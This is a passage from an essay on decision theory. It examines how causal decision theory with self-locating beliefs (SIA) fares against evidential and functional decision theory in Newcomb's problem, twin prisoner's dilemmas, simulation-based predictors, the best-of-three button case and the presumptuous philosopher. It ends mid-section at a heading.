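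Dai asks why anyone would bother with the check when the driver could remember the best plan, or work it out again at each exit, and then carry it out. Piccione and Rubinstein say that commitment to the *ex ante* optimal policy is "obviously the normative rule of behavior". Working the plan out again would also help a driver who never stopped at the bar, whereas the check alone might leave him always exiting.

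One reason to want the check is that the driver uses his beliefs in it. An agent that follows the plan never uses the probability that it is at the first exit, and Dai concedes in the comments that this is not very satisfying as an account of knowledge. The theorem shows that a driver can have such a probability, act on it, and still do what he planned. For someone who thinks that an agent should choose by its present beliefs, this is an advantage of CDT with SIA over EDT with SIA. The theorem doesn't explain how the driver came to expect the good policy in the first place.

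A second reason is practical. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* motivates studying the weaker causal and evidential tests by noting that optimal policies are hard to compute when agents forget, even with a single agent. An agent that can't find the best policy can still look for one that it has no reason to deviate from, but in a problem like Dai's that policy may not be the best.

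## Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma with a twin: what physical causality leaves out

CDT with SIA works for the absent-minded driver because an exact copy of him makes the only other decision that matters, and for all he knows he is that copy. Newcomb's problem replaces the copy with a prediction, and the prisoner's dilemma with a twin replaces it with another person who reasons the same way. People who reject CDT do so largely because of its answers to these two problems.

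### Two problems with the same payoffs

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and left it empty otherwise. The agent can't see whether the million is there, unlike in the version with open boxes.

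In the twin case, two copies of a deterministic computer program run in identical rooms far apart, and each cares only about its own money. A copy can cooperate, which gives the *other* copy $1,000,000, or defect, which gives itself $1,000. David Lewis argued in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem, and with these amounts the payoffs are the same in both.

| | Box full, or twin cooperates | Box empty, or twin defects |
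| --- | --- | --- |
| One-box, or cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box, or defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent can't affect what is in the box or what the twin does, so it uses the same probability q for the left-hand column whichever act it considers. One-boxing is then worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so the agent takes both boxes. By the same reasoning, it defects against its twin.

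An EDT agent lets q vary with the act. If the predictor is right with probability r, one-boxing is worth r × 1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth (1 − r) × 1,000,000 + 1,000, so the agent one-boxes whenever r is above 50.05%. It also cooperates with a twin who is at least that likely to make the same choice. An FDT agent makes the same choices here, because both the prediction and the twin's choice depend on the output of the agent's decision procedure.

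### Is two-boxing a mistake?

In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 31% of philosophers chose two boxes in Newcomb's problem and 21% chose one, while nearly all the rest gave some other answer.

Causalists argue that the agent should take both boxes because the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and nothing the agent does now will change that. A friend who could see inside and wanted the agent to be rich would recommend taking both boxes whatever she saw.

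One-boxers reply that they nearly always leave with a million dollars, while two-boxers nearly always leave with a thousand. Causalists answer that the two groups had different options. A typical one-boxer took $1,000,000 when $1,001,000 was available, whereas a typical two-boxer took $1,000 when the alternative was nothing. On this view, the predictor rewards people who are disposed to choose badly. Acquiring that disposition before the prediction may be profitable, but so may acquiring a false belief if somebody offers a prize for it.

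This defence is less convincing in the twin case, where nobody is rewarding a disposition. The two copies run the same program on the same inputs, so they will do the same thing, and the only possible outcomes are $1,000,000 each or $1,000 each. Suppose a CDT copy starts out 99% sure that the other will defect. It values cooperating at $10,000 and defecting at $11,000, so it defects. But if it cooperated, the other copy would too, so it should expect $1,000,000 from cooperating rather than $10,000.

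A causalist can agree and say that the $10,000 was meant as what the copy would get on average if it cooperated and the other copy's behaviour stayed the same, not as a forecast. The disagreement is then about why an agent should care what would happen in a situation that it knows can't arise.

One-boxing also becomes more tempting with practice. Suppose you play a thousand rounds with toy money, and the opaque box is full every time you one-box and empty every time you two-box, however hard you try to trick the predictor. When the real money appears, most people would probably feel that they were choosing what the box contains. A causalist accepts the pattern but points out that taking both boxes would have earned you another $1,000 in every round in which you one-boxed.

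*Operationalizing FDT* counts two-boxing and defecting against a twin among the reasons to doubt CDT, while granting that some of CDT's defenders will accept these verdicts or dispute the cases. Hebbar also thinks that a decision theory should give the right answer for the right reason. A commenter sees a tension between this view and Hebbar's list of unappealing cases. The commenter suggests that if reasons are what count, one should ask what it means for a decision to have good consequences, instead of checking a theory's verdicts against intuition. A causalist could welcome that standard, since CDT gives a clear account of what good consequences are.

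### Perhaps the agent is the prediction

A CDT agent can also one-box if the predictor works by simulating the agent in front of the two boxes and observing what the simulation does. The simulation must not be able to tell that it is a simulation, or it might behave differently from the real agent. The real agent therefore cannot rule out being the simulation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested in 2005 that this uncertainty matters to the decision.

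If the agent is the simulation, one-boxing *causes* the predictor to fill the box, which makes the real agent $1,000,000 richer. If the agent is real, one-boxing costs $1,000. As Cooper and colleagues calculate, an agent that gives each possibility a credence of 1/2 values one-boxing over two-boxing by

½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = $499,500

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the agent's credence that it is the simulation is above 1 in 1,001, so the agent doesn't need to be this uncertain.

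An FDT agent one-boxes for a different reason, since it takes its choice to determine both the prediction and the physical act. The CDT agent here controls one or the other, depending on which copy it is. Evaluated in advance, a policy of one-boxing is worth $999,000 more than a policy of two-boxing. The CDT agent calculates half that difference because it splits its credence between two positions and counts only one act. It therefore accounts for the number of its copies once, as the absent-minded driver does.

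A less reliable predictor raises the question of how to update. Suppose the predictor is right 75% of the time, so that a policy of one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. Cooper and colleagues model this predictor with a fair coin. On heads, it fills the box at random, with probability 1/2. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation one-boxes. If the agent one-boxes, the chance of a full box is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4, which matches the predictor's 75% accuracy.

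The agent now faces a version of Sleeping Beauty, because it makes the choice once on heads and twice on tails.

| | Heads, real | Tails, real | Tails, simulated | Gain from one-boxing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | $249,250 |
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | $332,667 |

Both agents one-box when the transparent box contains $1,000, but only the thirder reliably follows the policy that was best in advance. Suppose the transparent box contains $400,000 instead. A policy of one-boxing is then worth $750,000, and a policy of two-boxing is worth $650,000. The thirder calculates that one-boxing gains ⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $400,000, or about $66,667, relative to two-boxing, and takes one box. The halfer calculates a difference of ¼ × $1,000,000 − ¾ × $400,000, a loss of $50,000, and takes both. The simulation reply thus gives a CDT agent another reason to use SIA.

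### Which links can simulations reproduce?

The coin turns Newcomb's problem into a problem with exact copies, where every *ex ante* optimal policy is ratifiable under CDT with SIA. Cooper and colleagues ask how many other problems one can treat this way.

In their setting, an agent chooses a policy, meaning a probability for each act. The world contains "dependants", things whose behaviour may vary with that policy, such as a predictor, a twin or the agent itself. Each dependant has a dependence function F, which maps the agent's policy to the dependant's own probability for each act. If p is the agent's probability of one-boxing, an exact copy has F(p) = p, and the 75% predictor fills the box with probability F(p) = 1/4 + p/2. The problem unfolds as a series of states. In each state, one dependant draws an act from its probabilities, which leads to another state or to a final payoff. A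 policy's value in advance includes the effect of the dependants' responses to it.

A dependant can be modelled with simulations if its behaviour results from drawing some number of acts independently from the agent's policy and applying a fixed rule to them. Cooper and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when F can be written as a polynomial in the act probabilities with no negative coefficients.

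A predictor that relies on simulations can't implement the function F(p) = 4p(1 − p), which requires it never to fill the box if p = 0 and always to fill it if p = 1/2. To meet the first requirement, the predictor must leave the box empty whenever every simulation two-boxes. But an agent that one-boxes half the time will sometimes two-box in every simulation, so the predictor can't always fill the box for that agent.

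Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who have robbed a bank. Theodora takes a sleeping drug that stops her from forming new memories, and she wakes twice to make her decision. If she defects either time, she incriminates Dorothea. Dorothea's payoffs are as follows.

| | Theodora cooperates twice | Theodora defects at least once |
| --- | --- | --- |
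| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Dorothea thinks that her sister reasons much as she does but is less decisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate at each awakening with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea at each awakening, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. Over two awakenings there would be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so under SIA, Dorothea's credence that she is the real one is 1/7.

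If she is herself, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her choice changes the majority only when the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). It then raises Theodora's chance of cooperating at that awakening from 1/6 to 5/6. That benefits the real Dorothea by 3, but only if Theodora also cooperates at her other awakening. Cooperating is therefore better than defecting by

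6/7 × 3 × F(p) × (4/3)p(1 − p) − 1/7 × 2

A policy that mixes the two acts is ratifiable when this is zero.

| Chance that Dorothea cooperates | Value in advance | Ratifiable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes |
| 0.88 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

The best policy is ratifiable, but so are the worst policy and the policy of always defecting. Wei Dai found the same weakness in the absent-minded driver problem.

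The figure of 1/7 also depends on how many simulations Theodora happens to run. If she ran four and ignored one of them, she would behave the same way, but Dorothea's credence in being herself would be 1/9. Cooper and colleagues show that such choices never affect which policies are ratifiable. This is reassuring for someone who wants to make good decisions, but it gives little help to someone who wants to know where she is, because Dorothea can decide equally well with either of two incompatible credences.

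### Beliefs that follow the strength of the link

In a second version of the story, Dorothea takes a drug that makes her choose at random 20% of the time, so if she plans to cooperate with probability p, she actually cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She thinks Theodora will cooperate at both awakenings with that same probability, and therefore at each one with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). This square root isn't a polynomial in p, so no fixed number of simulations can reproduce Theodora's behaviour.

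Theodora could approximate it, though, by running a very large number of simulations and taking the square root of the share that cooperated. Cooper and colleagues prove that such approximations exist for every continuous dependence function, and that some sequence of ratifiable policies for the approximate problems approaches the best policies for the real one. In Dorothea's case, cooperating for certain is the only ratifiable policy once there are enough simulations.

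They also describe a rule that needs no simulations, which they call Generalised Generalised Thirding. Suppose the agent shifts its policy a small fraction ε of the way towards always doing act a. A dependant's behaviour will then shift too. One describes that shift with a weight ρ and a target behaviour τ(a), chosen so that the dependant moves a fraction ρε of the way from its present behaviour towards τ(a). The agent's credence in being in a state s that belongs to this dependant is

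P(s) ∝ ρ × (expected number of visits to s)

and if the agent is there, it takes its doing a to mean that the dependant does τ(a). For an exact copy, ρ can be 1 and τ(a) is just a, which gives ordinary SIA. A dependant that doesn't respond to the agent's policy at all can have a weight of 0.

Suppose the medicated Dorothea expects to cooperate for certain. One allowed choice is to give both sisters a weight of 1. Theodora decides twice and Dorothea once, so Dorothea's credence in being herself is 1/3. If she is herself, choosing to cooperate raises the chance that she does so by 0.8, at a cost of 1.6. If she is Theodora, it raises the chance of two cooperative awakenings by 0.4, a gain of 1.2. Overall, cooperating is better by

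2/3 × 1.2 − 1/3 × 1.6 ≈ 0.27

so she has no reason to depart from her plan. The plan is also the best one in advance, worth 2.9 compared with 2.1 for always defecting.

The general theorem covers every problem whose dependence functions are differentiable. With these beliefs, a policy is ratifiable for a CDT agent exactly when it passes the test of small changes used for problems with exact copies, and every *ex ante* optimal policy passes it. The proof is similar, except that the credences now reflect how strongly each dependant responds as well as how often it acts.

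The slope has to exist, however. It doesn't exist at zero if a predictor poisons a bottle of wine whenever the agent has *any* positive probability of drinking it. Safe wine is worth 1, poisoned wine −100 and no wine 0, so the best policy is never to drink. But an agent that expects never to drink knows that the wine is safe. If it is the actual agent, it would gain 1 by drinking. If it is the predictor, its choice makes no difference, because nobody will drink the wine. It therefore prefers to drink, so the best policy isn't ratifiable. Cooper and colleagues prove that no other self-locating beliefs would help, provided the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist and none to being in a state that can't occur.

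Their results also require dependants to randomise independently. In a case adapted from Oesterheld and Conitzer, an agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes. A predictor has simulated the agent and put $3 in the box that the simulation left behind, or in a random box if the simulation took neither. If the agent and the simulation can toss separate coins, the agent should pick a box at random, for an average profit of 50 cents. If their coins always match, the agent can never find the $3 and should take neither box. But an agent that expects to take neither believes that the $3 was placed at random, so it values each box at $1.50, which is more than the $1 price.

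### A twin who simulates nobody

When the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a simulation, the agent might be what determines the prediction. This is harder to say about a twin, because Dorothea's sister decides for herself. Talking about simulations inside her is only a way of describing how her choices vary with Dorothea's.

The simulation reply also depends on what the simulated agent wants. In the calculation above, the simulation one-boxes to make the real agent richer. Suppose instead that each cares only about itself, and the predictor switches the simulation off once it has chosen. The simulation has nothing to gain either way, while the real agent gains $1,000 by two-boxing. An agent who gives credence 1/2 to being the simulation therefore expects to gain $500 more by two-boxing.

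The two programs in the twin case are selfish, so uncertainty about identity gives them no causal reason to cooperate. A copy that doesn't know which room it is in still knows that defecting will give it $1,000, whichever copy it is. For CDT to recommend cooperation, each copy would need to think, "I may be the other one, and if so I should make this one rich." Cooper and colleagues build that attitude into their model, where the agent judges every outcome by the same payoffs, whichever dependant it might be. Dorothea is self-interested, yet even to the extent that she believes she is inside Theodora, she aims to shorten Dorothea's sentence. One could object that people ought to care about their copies, but then CDT recommends cooperation because the agent's values have changed, and a selfish CDT agent still defects.

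The twins may also be able to tell themselves apart. If the first wears blue shoes and the second wears red, each can see which twin she is, but this hardly weakens the link between their choices. Cooper and colleagues mention this case as a reason for leaving observations out of their basic model, since CDT may miss the best policy when an agent rules out being something that depends on it. They therefore allow an agent to have credence in being something that sees different things. The first twin would have to see her blue shoes and still give some credence to being the twin in red. Oesterheld's repair required something similar of Beauty in the white room.

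Some predictors also don't need a simulation. They might judge people from their genes or from a long record of how similar people behaved. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent could still identify with the prediction, because anything certain to act exactly as the agent does should count as a copy. That seems most plausible for a detailed model of the agent's reasoning, and much less plausible for a gene that merely correlates with one-boxing.

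Even where the reply works, it may give the right answer for the wrong reason. Most people who are drawn to one-boxing think that taking one box will leave them with a million dollars and taking two will leave them with a thousand. They aren't worried that they might be simulations, and they would think the same however the predictor worked.

### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

The twin case may have a counterpart in the real universe. If the universe is large enough, it contains many distant civilisations whose members reason somewhat as we do but want different things. "Evidential cooperation in large worlds" (ECL) is the idea that we should give some weight to what they want, because our doing so is evidence that they do the same for us. Caspar Oesterheld developed it in 2017. The civilisations don't communicate or bargain. Each does something the others would value and assumes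 that similar reasoners will do the same.

For example, suppose there are N other civilisations, and all of them care about what happens elsewhere. Each can do something worth 10 by its own values and nothing by anyone else's, or cooperate by doing something worth 7 by its own values and 1 by the values of each of the others. If everyone cooperates, each civilisation gets 7 + N. Suppose an EDT agent's cooperating raises the probability that each of the others cooperates by d. Leaving out what the others would have contributed anyway, the agent expects 7 + N × d from cooperating and 10 from not cooperating, so it cooperates if d is above 3/N. This is impossible with three or fewer other civilisations, because d can't exceed 1, but with a thousand, d only has to be above 0.3%.

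A CDT agent compares 10 with 7 and chooses the first option, however many civilisations there are. It holds their behaviour fixed because they are too far away for its act to affect them. Uncertainty about identity doesn't change this, since people on Earth know a great deal about where they are and what they value.

Advance commitments can repair many of CDT's other results. A CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem next week can bind itself today to take one box, which causes the predictor to put the million in that box. A program that knows somebody will copy it tomorrow can bind itself to cooperate, and both copies will inherit the commitment. CDT recommends both commitments because they have good physical effects. Hebbar accepts that they would work but denies that they explain why one should cooperate with a twin. He thinks it would make no sense to defect just because one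 had not committed beforehand.

A commitment has to come early enough to affect the prediction or the twin. If the predictor relied on the agent's genes, no promise the agent makes will change what is in the box. With ECL, which Hebbar says we are "born into", no earlier commitment would have helped, because distant civilisations don't develop their ways of thinking in response to anything we do.

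How much this counts against CDT depends on what one thinks of ECL. Oesterheld takes it very seriously. He estimates that acting on it is worth as much to his values as giving agents who share them, in situations like his, 1.5 to 5 times the resources. Hebbar finds ECL compelling in context but can imagine rejecting it on reflection. He therefore considers it a weaker objection to CDT than defecting against a twin, but more relevant to humans in practice.

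A convinced causalist thinks an agent loses nothing by defecting. The distant civilisations will do whatever they were going to do, so an agent that cooperates gives up 3 units of value for nothing. William MacAskill and colleagues argued in 2021 that even people who lean towards CDT should often act as EDT recommends, because much more is at stake if EDT is correct and many agents' choices are linked to one's own. That argument has some force for a person who is seriously unsure which theory is right. Someone who gives EDT only a tiny probability can fairly object that its recommendation prevails only because the possible payoff is enormous.

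## The best-of-three button: a causal agent that cannot tip the outcome

A selfish CDT agent defects against its twin even when it can't tell which of the two it is. The best-of-three problem, another case against CDT in *Operationalizing FDT*, removes the selfishness, since all the copies want the same person to be rich. Each copy knows that it may be any of them, but CDT still recommends an act that leaves that person with nothing.

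Someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances, so all three copies act the same way. Each copy can press a green button or do nothing. The agent gets $1,000 if at least two copies press, and loses $1 for each copy that presses.

The three copies will all do the same thing, so the agent ends up with either $1,000 − $3 = $997 or nothing. An EDT agent presses because its pressing is conclusive evidence that the others press too. An FDT agent presses because its decision procedure determines what all three do. Both can update by SIA without harm, since there are three copies whatever they choose.

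A CDT agent holds the other two copies' behaviour fixed, which leaves it three cases to consider.

| What the other two copies do | Total if this copy presses | Total if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both press | $997 | $998 |
| One presses | $998 | −$1 |
| Neither presses | −$1 | $0 |

The causal agent saves $1 by not pressing, whether it expects the others to press or not. Pressing is worth the $1 only in the middle row, where it raises the number of presses from one to two. But the agent knows that the other two act alike, so it gives that row probability zero. It is like a voter who would have to pay to vote and is certain the election won't be close.

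Updating by SIA doesn't change this. The agent assigns probability 1/3 to being each of the three copies, but pressing is worse by $1 in every position, so it is worse by $1 on average. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent could take one box because a single simulation was enough to fill it, but here no copy can win the prize by itself.

Remembering a good plan doesn't help either, although it was enough for the absent-minded driver in Wei Dai's version. A copy that remembers planning to press, and expects the others to follow the plan, still prefers to save the dollar. As in the twin case, the agent would have to bind itself before the simulations start.

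### A penalty that no copy can incur

*Operationalizing FDT* also describes a variant called the "impossible penalty". The prize is the same and pressing is free, except that the agent loses $1 if *exactly one* copy presses.

| What the other two copies do | Total if this copy presses | Total if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both press | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One presses | $1,000 | −$1 |
| Neither presses | −$1 | $0 |

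Three identical deterministic copies can never produce exactly one press, so the agent never pays the penalty. Always pressing is now ratifiable, but only weakly, because a copy that is sure the others will press gets $1,000 whatever it does. Never pressing is strictly ratifiable, because a copy that expects the others not to press thinks pressing would lose it $1.

Even the slightest doubt that it will press makes the agent prefer not to. Suppose it is 99% sure that it will press and certain that all three copies will match. It then gives probability 1% to the bottom row and values pressing at one cent less than not pressing. If this makes it less confident that it will press, the disadvantage grows, and it can end up not pressing and forgoing $1,000 to avoid a fine that nobody can receive.

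Whether CDT permits this depends on how it treats a choice between ratifiable options. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, distinguishes a "permissive" version, which lets the agent choose any ratifiable option, from a "best-equilibrium" version, which allows only the best of them. A best-equilibrium agent presses in the impossible-penalty case, because pressing is ratifiable and leads to $1,000 instead of $0. In the original best-of-three case it still does nothing, because pressing isn't ratifiable there.

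The best-equilibrium version has its own drawbacks. It ranks the ratifiable options by how well the agent should expect to do if it chooses them, which is close to EDT's standard. It can also make an agent abandon a plan halfway. In one of Schwarz's examples, an agent decides whether to press one button and then another, and a predictor has set the payoffs according to what it expects the agent to do. At the start, the only ratifiable plan is to press both, which pays $10. Once the agent has pressed the first button, stopping there is also ratifiable and pays $12, so a best-equilibrium agent stops.

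### Are impossible outcomes a problem only for CDT?

FDT agents also reason about impossible outcomes, since they have to suppose that their procedure gives an output it doesn't give. Hebbar concedes this in a footnote, but finds FDT's use of such suppositions more reasonable in specific cases and CDT's use of them here "totally unreasonable". Hebbar describes this as a subjective opinion.

One difference supports his reaction. When an FDT agent that will in fact press imagines not pressing, it imagines all three copies doing nothing and a payoff of $0. That outcome is impossible for this agent, but an agent with a different program would get it. A CDT agent fears an outcome in which one copy presses while the other two do nothing, which no deterministic program could produce in three identical simulations.

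*Contaminated Worlds Theory*, an essay critical of FDT, argues that impossible suppositions aren't especially hard to model, and that FDT's real problem is that it doesn't specify what else changes along with the procedure's output. As in the hitchhiker's case, that gap doesn't matter here, because the problem stipulates that all three copies run the same procedure.

A causalist can answer, as in the twin case, that the agent can imagine a lone press without predicting one. This answer still doesn't explain why the agent should care what one press contributes on its own when it knows that all three copies will act alike.

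### Letting the copies randomise

The theorem that every *ex ante* optimal policy is ratifiable for a CDT agent with SIA assumes that the agent can randomise, so it doesn't cover deterministic agents. One reader of *Operationalizing FDT* therefore replied that the objection disappears if the agent can freely and precisely choose its probability of pressing the button.

Let each copy press with probability p, independently of the others, and let the prize be V dollars. The chance that at least two copies press is 3p² − 2p³, and the average cost is 3p, so the policy is worth

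V(3p² − 2p³) − 3p

The slope of this expression is 6Vp(1 − p) − 3, which is zero when

p(1 − p) = 1/(2V)

If V is at least 3, the larger of the two solutions is the best policy. A single copy's press wins the prize only if exactly one of the others presses, which has probability 2p(1 − p), so under CDT, pressing is worth 2Vp(1 − p) − 1 more than not pressing. This difference is zero at both solutions. A copy that expects the others to follow the best policy is therefore indifferent and has no reason to depart from it.

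With a prize of $5, the policies compare as follows.

| Chance of pressing | Gain to one copy from pressing | Value in advance | Ratifiable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −$1 | $0 | Yes |
| 0.1127 | $0 | −$0.162 | Yes |
| 0.8873 | $0 | $2.162 | Yes |
| 1 | −$1 | $2 | No |

Another reader objected that a copy whose counterparts press with probability 0.8873 would do better never to press, because that would be worth $2.262. A third reader redid the calculation and got $2.162, the same as for following the policy.

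With a prize of $1,000, the best policy is to press with a probability of about 0.9995. This is worth less than a tenth of a cent more than always pressing, so hardly anyone would randomise for the money. Randomising matters to a CDT agent because it leaves a 0.1% chance that exactly one of the other two presses, which is just enough for the expected gain from pressing to cover its $1 cost.

The same calculation shows where CDT's test goes wrong without randomisation. *Imperfect-Recall Games* describes CDT's valuation of a policy change, judged in advance, as a first-order approximation, which can be badly wrong for large changes. The approximation extends the slope at the agent's present policy in a straight line. When the agent never presses and the prize is $1,000, the slope is −3, so the approximation gives −$3 as the value of always pressing, which is really $997. When the agent always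 presses, the slope is again −3, and the approximation gives $1,000 as the value of never pressing, which is really $0. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) recommends such slopes as a practical basis for algorithms, but they are of little use to an agent that can only choose between always pressing and never pressing.

### How robust is the good policy?

The reader who proposed randomising added that never pressing is also ratifiable, "and more robustly so". A copy that expects nobody to press prefers not pressing by a dollar, while a copy that expects copies to follow the best policy is indifferent between pressing and not pressing.

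In another respect, though, the good policy is the more robust of the two when the prize is large. With $1,000 at stake, a copy prefers to press if it expects each of the others to press independently with a probability between 0.05% and 99.95%. Only an agent that starts out almost certain it won't press has a reason to settle on never pressing. With a $5 prize, the range shrinks to about 11% to 89%.

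The conditions on randomising are more of a problem. Suppose the prize is $1,000 and each copy can randomise only with one roll of a ten-sided die. A copy that expects the others each to press with probability 0.9 values pressing at $179 more than not pressing, but if it expects them to press for certain, it prefers not to press. No available probability of pressing above zero is ratifiable, so the agent is back to never pressing.

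The random device also has to be free. Yudkowsky and Soares show why with Death in Damascus, where Death has predicted whether Carl will be in Damascus or Aleppo and is waiting for him there. Under a procedure defended by the philosopher James Joyce, Carl ends up giving each city a probability of about 50%, so he believes he has about an even chance of surviving in either. When someone offers him, at a small price, a truly random coin that would give him a 50% chance of escaping, he declines because he thinks he already has that chance. *Dicing with death* discusses a similar case by Arif Ahmed, in which CDT also seems to advise against paying a small fee to toss a coin.

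The copies at the button are in Carl's position. A copy that expects the others to follow the best policy gets the same expected payoff whether it presses, doesn't press or uses the device, so it won't pay even a cent for the device. A policy of paying to randomise is therefore not ratifiable.

Finally, the copies must randomise *independently*. A simulator that reproduces the agent's circumstances exactly might also reproduce the state of its random number generator. The copies would then always make the same choice. A policy of pressing with probability p would be worth 997p, so the best policy would be to always press. But no copy could tip the outcome, so CDT would reject pressing, as it does for a deterministic agent.

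### When the copies might disagree

An agent that can't randomise may still be unsure whether the other two copies will make the same choice as each other. The same reader suggested that a CDT agent presses if it is no more than 99% sure that they will. It actually needs less doubt than that, because the expected gain from pressing is $1,000 times the probability that exactly one of the other two presses, minus $1. The agent therefore presses if that probability is above 0.1%.

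A causal agent has a reason to press only if it thinks the other two might disagree with each other. If it gives probability 1/2 to both pressing and 1/2 to neither pressing, it is very unsure what will happen but still has no reason to press.

Computer errors could create the right kind of doubt. Suppose each computer independently has a small chance e of reversing its copy's decision. The other two then disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), whether the program's output is to press or not. If e is above about 0.05%, pressing is better whatever output the agent expects from its program, so a plan to press is the only ratifiable one. The agent earns about $997 without needing a prior agreement or a random device.

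This reply depends heavily on the size of the prize. With a $5 prize, always pressing still earns $2, but a CDT agent will press only if there is more than a 20% chance that the other two disagree, which requires each computer to fail more than 11% of the time. So Hebbar's choice of $1,000 makes the example vivid but also easier for causalists to answer.

The reply also gives a strange reason for pressing. With e at 0.1%, a CDT agent presses only because the computers might malfunction, not because it has noticed that pressing is the way to get the money. If an engineer made the computers perfectly reliable, the agent would stop pressing, although three reliable copies that pressed would still earn $997.

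### What is left of the objection

Cooper and colleagues allow randomisation in their model partly because the version of CDT they study "does not work well when randomisation is not possible", even where exact copies are the only complication. They report that a CDT agent that can't randomise may have no ratifiable policy, or only policies that lose to a Dutch book. In their two-box problem, where the predictor hides $3 in the box that the simulation didn't take, such an agent has no ratifiable policy. If it expects to take one box, it prefers the other, and if it expects to take neither, it prefers to take one. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) used an earlier version of this offer to argue that CDT agents voluntarily lose money.

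The best-of-three agent is better off than that, since it has a ratifiable policy and loses nothing by following it, although it fails to collect a prize. Dropping the ratifiability requirement wouldn't help it. Cooper and colleagues show that in the box problem, a CDT agent with some credence in being the real agent would not choose the best policy, whatever it believed about its own choice. The same holds at the button. However the agent splits its credence between "we all press" and "none of us do", pressing is worse by a dollar.

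The button is a fairly weak practical objection to CDT when the prize is large, because few agents could be 99.9% sure that two computers, or two brains, will agree. It is stronger for small prizes and for programs that share their random numbers. Hebbar notes that someone untroubled by one of his objections to CDT is less likely to be troubled by the others. The button should still trouble causalists who answered the twin case by supposing that the copies care about each other and can't tell which they are, because both are true here and the deterministic agent still gets $0.

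## The presumptuous philosopher: what updating and not updating each commit one to

The button case is an objection to what a CDT agent holds fixed. A CDT agent that updates by SIA must also accept what SIA implies about the universe, which some people find harder to accept than anything CDT implies about copies.

Nick Bostrom gave the standard example in 2002. Physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates. Both describe a finite cosmos, but the second cosmos has a trillion times as many observers. All the other evidence is neutral, and the physicists are about to run an experiment that will settle the matter. A philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary because SIA, applied to the fact that she exists, already makes the larger cosmos a trillion times more likely.

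Bostrom thinks the presumptuous philosopher is making a fool of herself, and her position looks even worse if the experiment goes against her. Suppose the experiment gives the right answer 99.9% of the time and indicates the smaller cosmos. Her odds on the larger one fall from a trillion to one to about a billion to one. She would need four such results in a row, with independent errors, to consider the two theories about equally likely.

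Armstrong points out that SIA counts only the observers who share one's evidence. If each cosmos contained exactly one philosopher in her position, she would give the two theories equal credence, because she would be more likely to exist in the larger cosmos but correspondingly less likely to be the philosopher there. SIA gives trillion-to-one odds in favor of the larger cosmos only if it also contains a trillion times as many philosophers like her, as the rest of this section assumes.

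### Biting the bullet

Carlsmith (2021), in *SIA > SSA, part 4*, suggests that the philosopher may be right. He compares the case to the "repugnant conclusion" in population ethics, which says that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Few philosophers like that conclusion, but the theories that avoid it tend to have worse problems. Carlsmith calls such a result a "good bullet", because accepting it leaves one with a simple theory. He doesn't insist that we accept the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion, and in his doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority?* (Carlsmith 2022), he still says only that we should consider accepting it.

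His main reason is that the philosopher reasons exactly as a thirder does in Sleeping Beauty. Cian Dorr and Frank Arntzenius have an argument for 1/3 that doesn't mention SIA. Suppose the researchers wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands. She should then give probability 1/4 to each combination of coin and day. If she learns that it isn't Tuesday with the coin having landed heads, the three remaining combinations are equally likely, so heads has probability 1/3. If the experiment instead lasts a trillion days, and she learns that it isn't any of the heads days after the first, the same steps make tails a trillion times more likely than heads. Anyone who accepts 1/3 but rejects the philosopher's odds has to find either a number of awakenings at which the argument stops working or a relevant difference between a coin and a law of physics.

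The alternatives also have problems. Suppose God tosses a fair coin, creating one person in a red jacket if it lands heads, and one person in red and 999,999 in blue if it lands tails. Under SIA, someone who finds herself in red gives heads and tails equal credence, but under SSA with all observers as the reference class, she considers heads a million times more likely than tails, which looks just as presumptuous.

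Minimal-reference-class SSA gives even odds both there and in Bostrom's case. But if either cosmos contains enough philosophers, some of them will see a misleading result by chance, so no result rules out either theory. A philosopher who uses SIA thinks the experiment is unnecessary, while one who uses minimal-reference-class SSA can learn nothing from it, and the second position seems further from ordinary science.

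The absurdity also comes partly from the philosopher's certainty about SIA. If she were only 95% sure of SIA, and would give even odds if it were wrong, averaging the two cases would make her 97.5% confident in the larger cosmos, or odds of 39:1. That is still a strong conclusion to draw from one's own existence, but it would leave good reason to run the experiment.

SIA is harder to defend when the numbers get very large. Someone can always increase the number of copies of you in a hypothesis faster than you can lower your credence in it. And if you give any credence to a universe with infinitely many people in your position, SIA makes you certain that you live in one. It then can't compare one infinite universe with another. Carlsmith admits all this, but replies that expected utility theory and total utilitarianism fail in similar cases and people still find them useful. That is a reason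 not to single SIA out, though it hardly makes the certainty more believable.

### What each agent will bet

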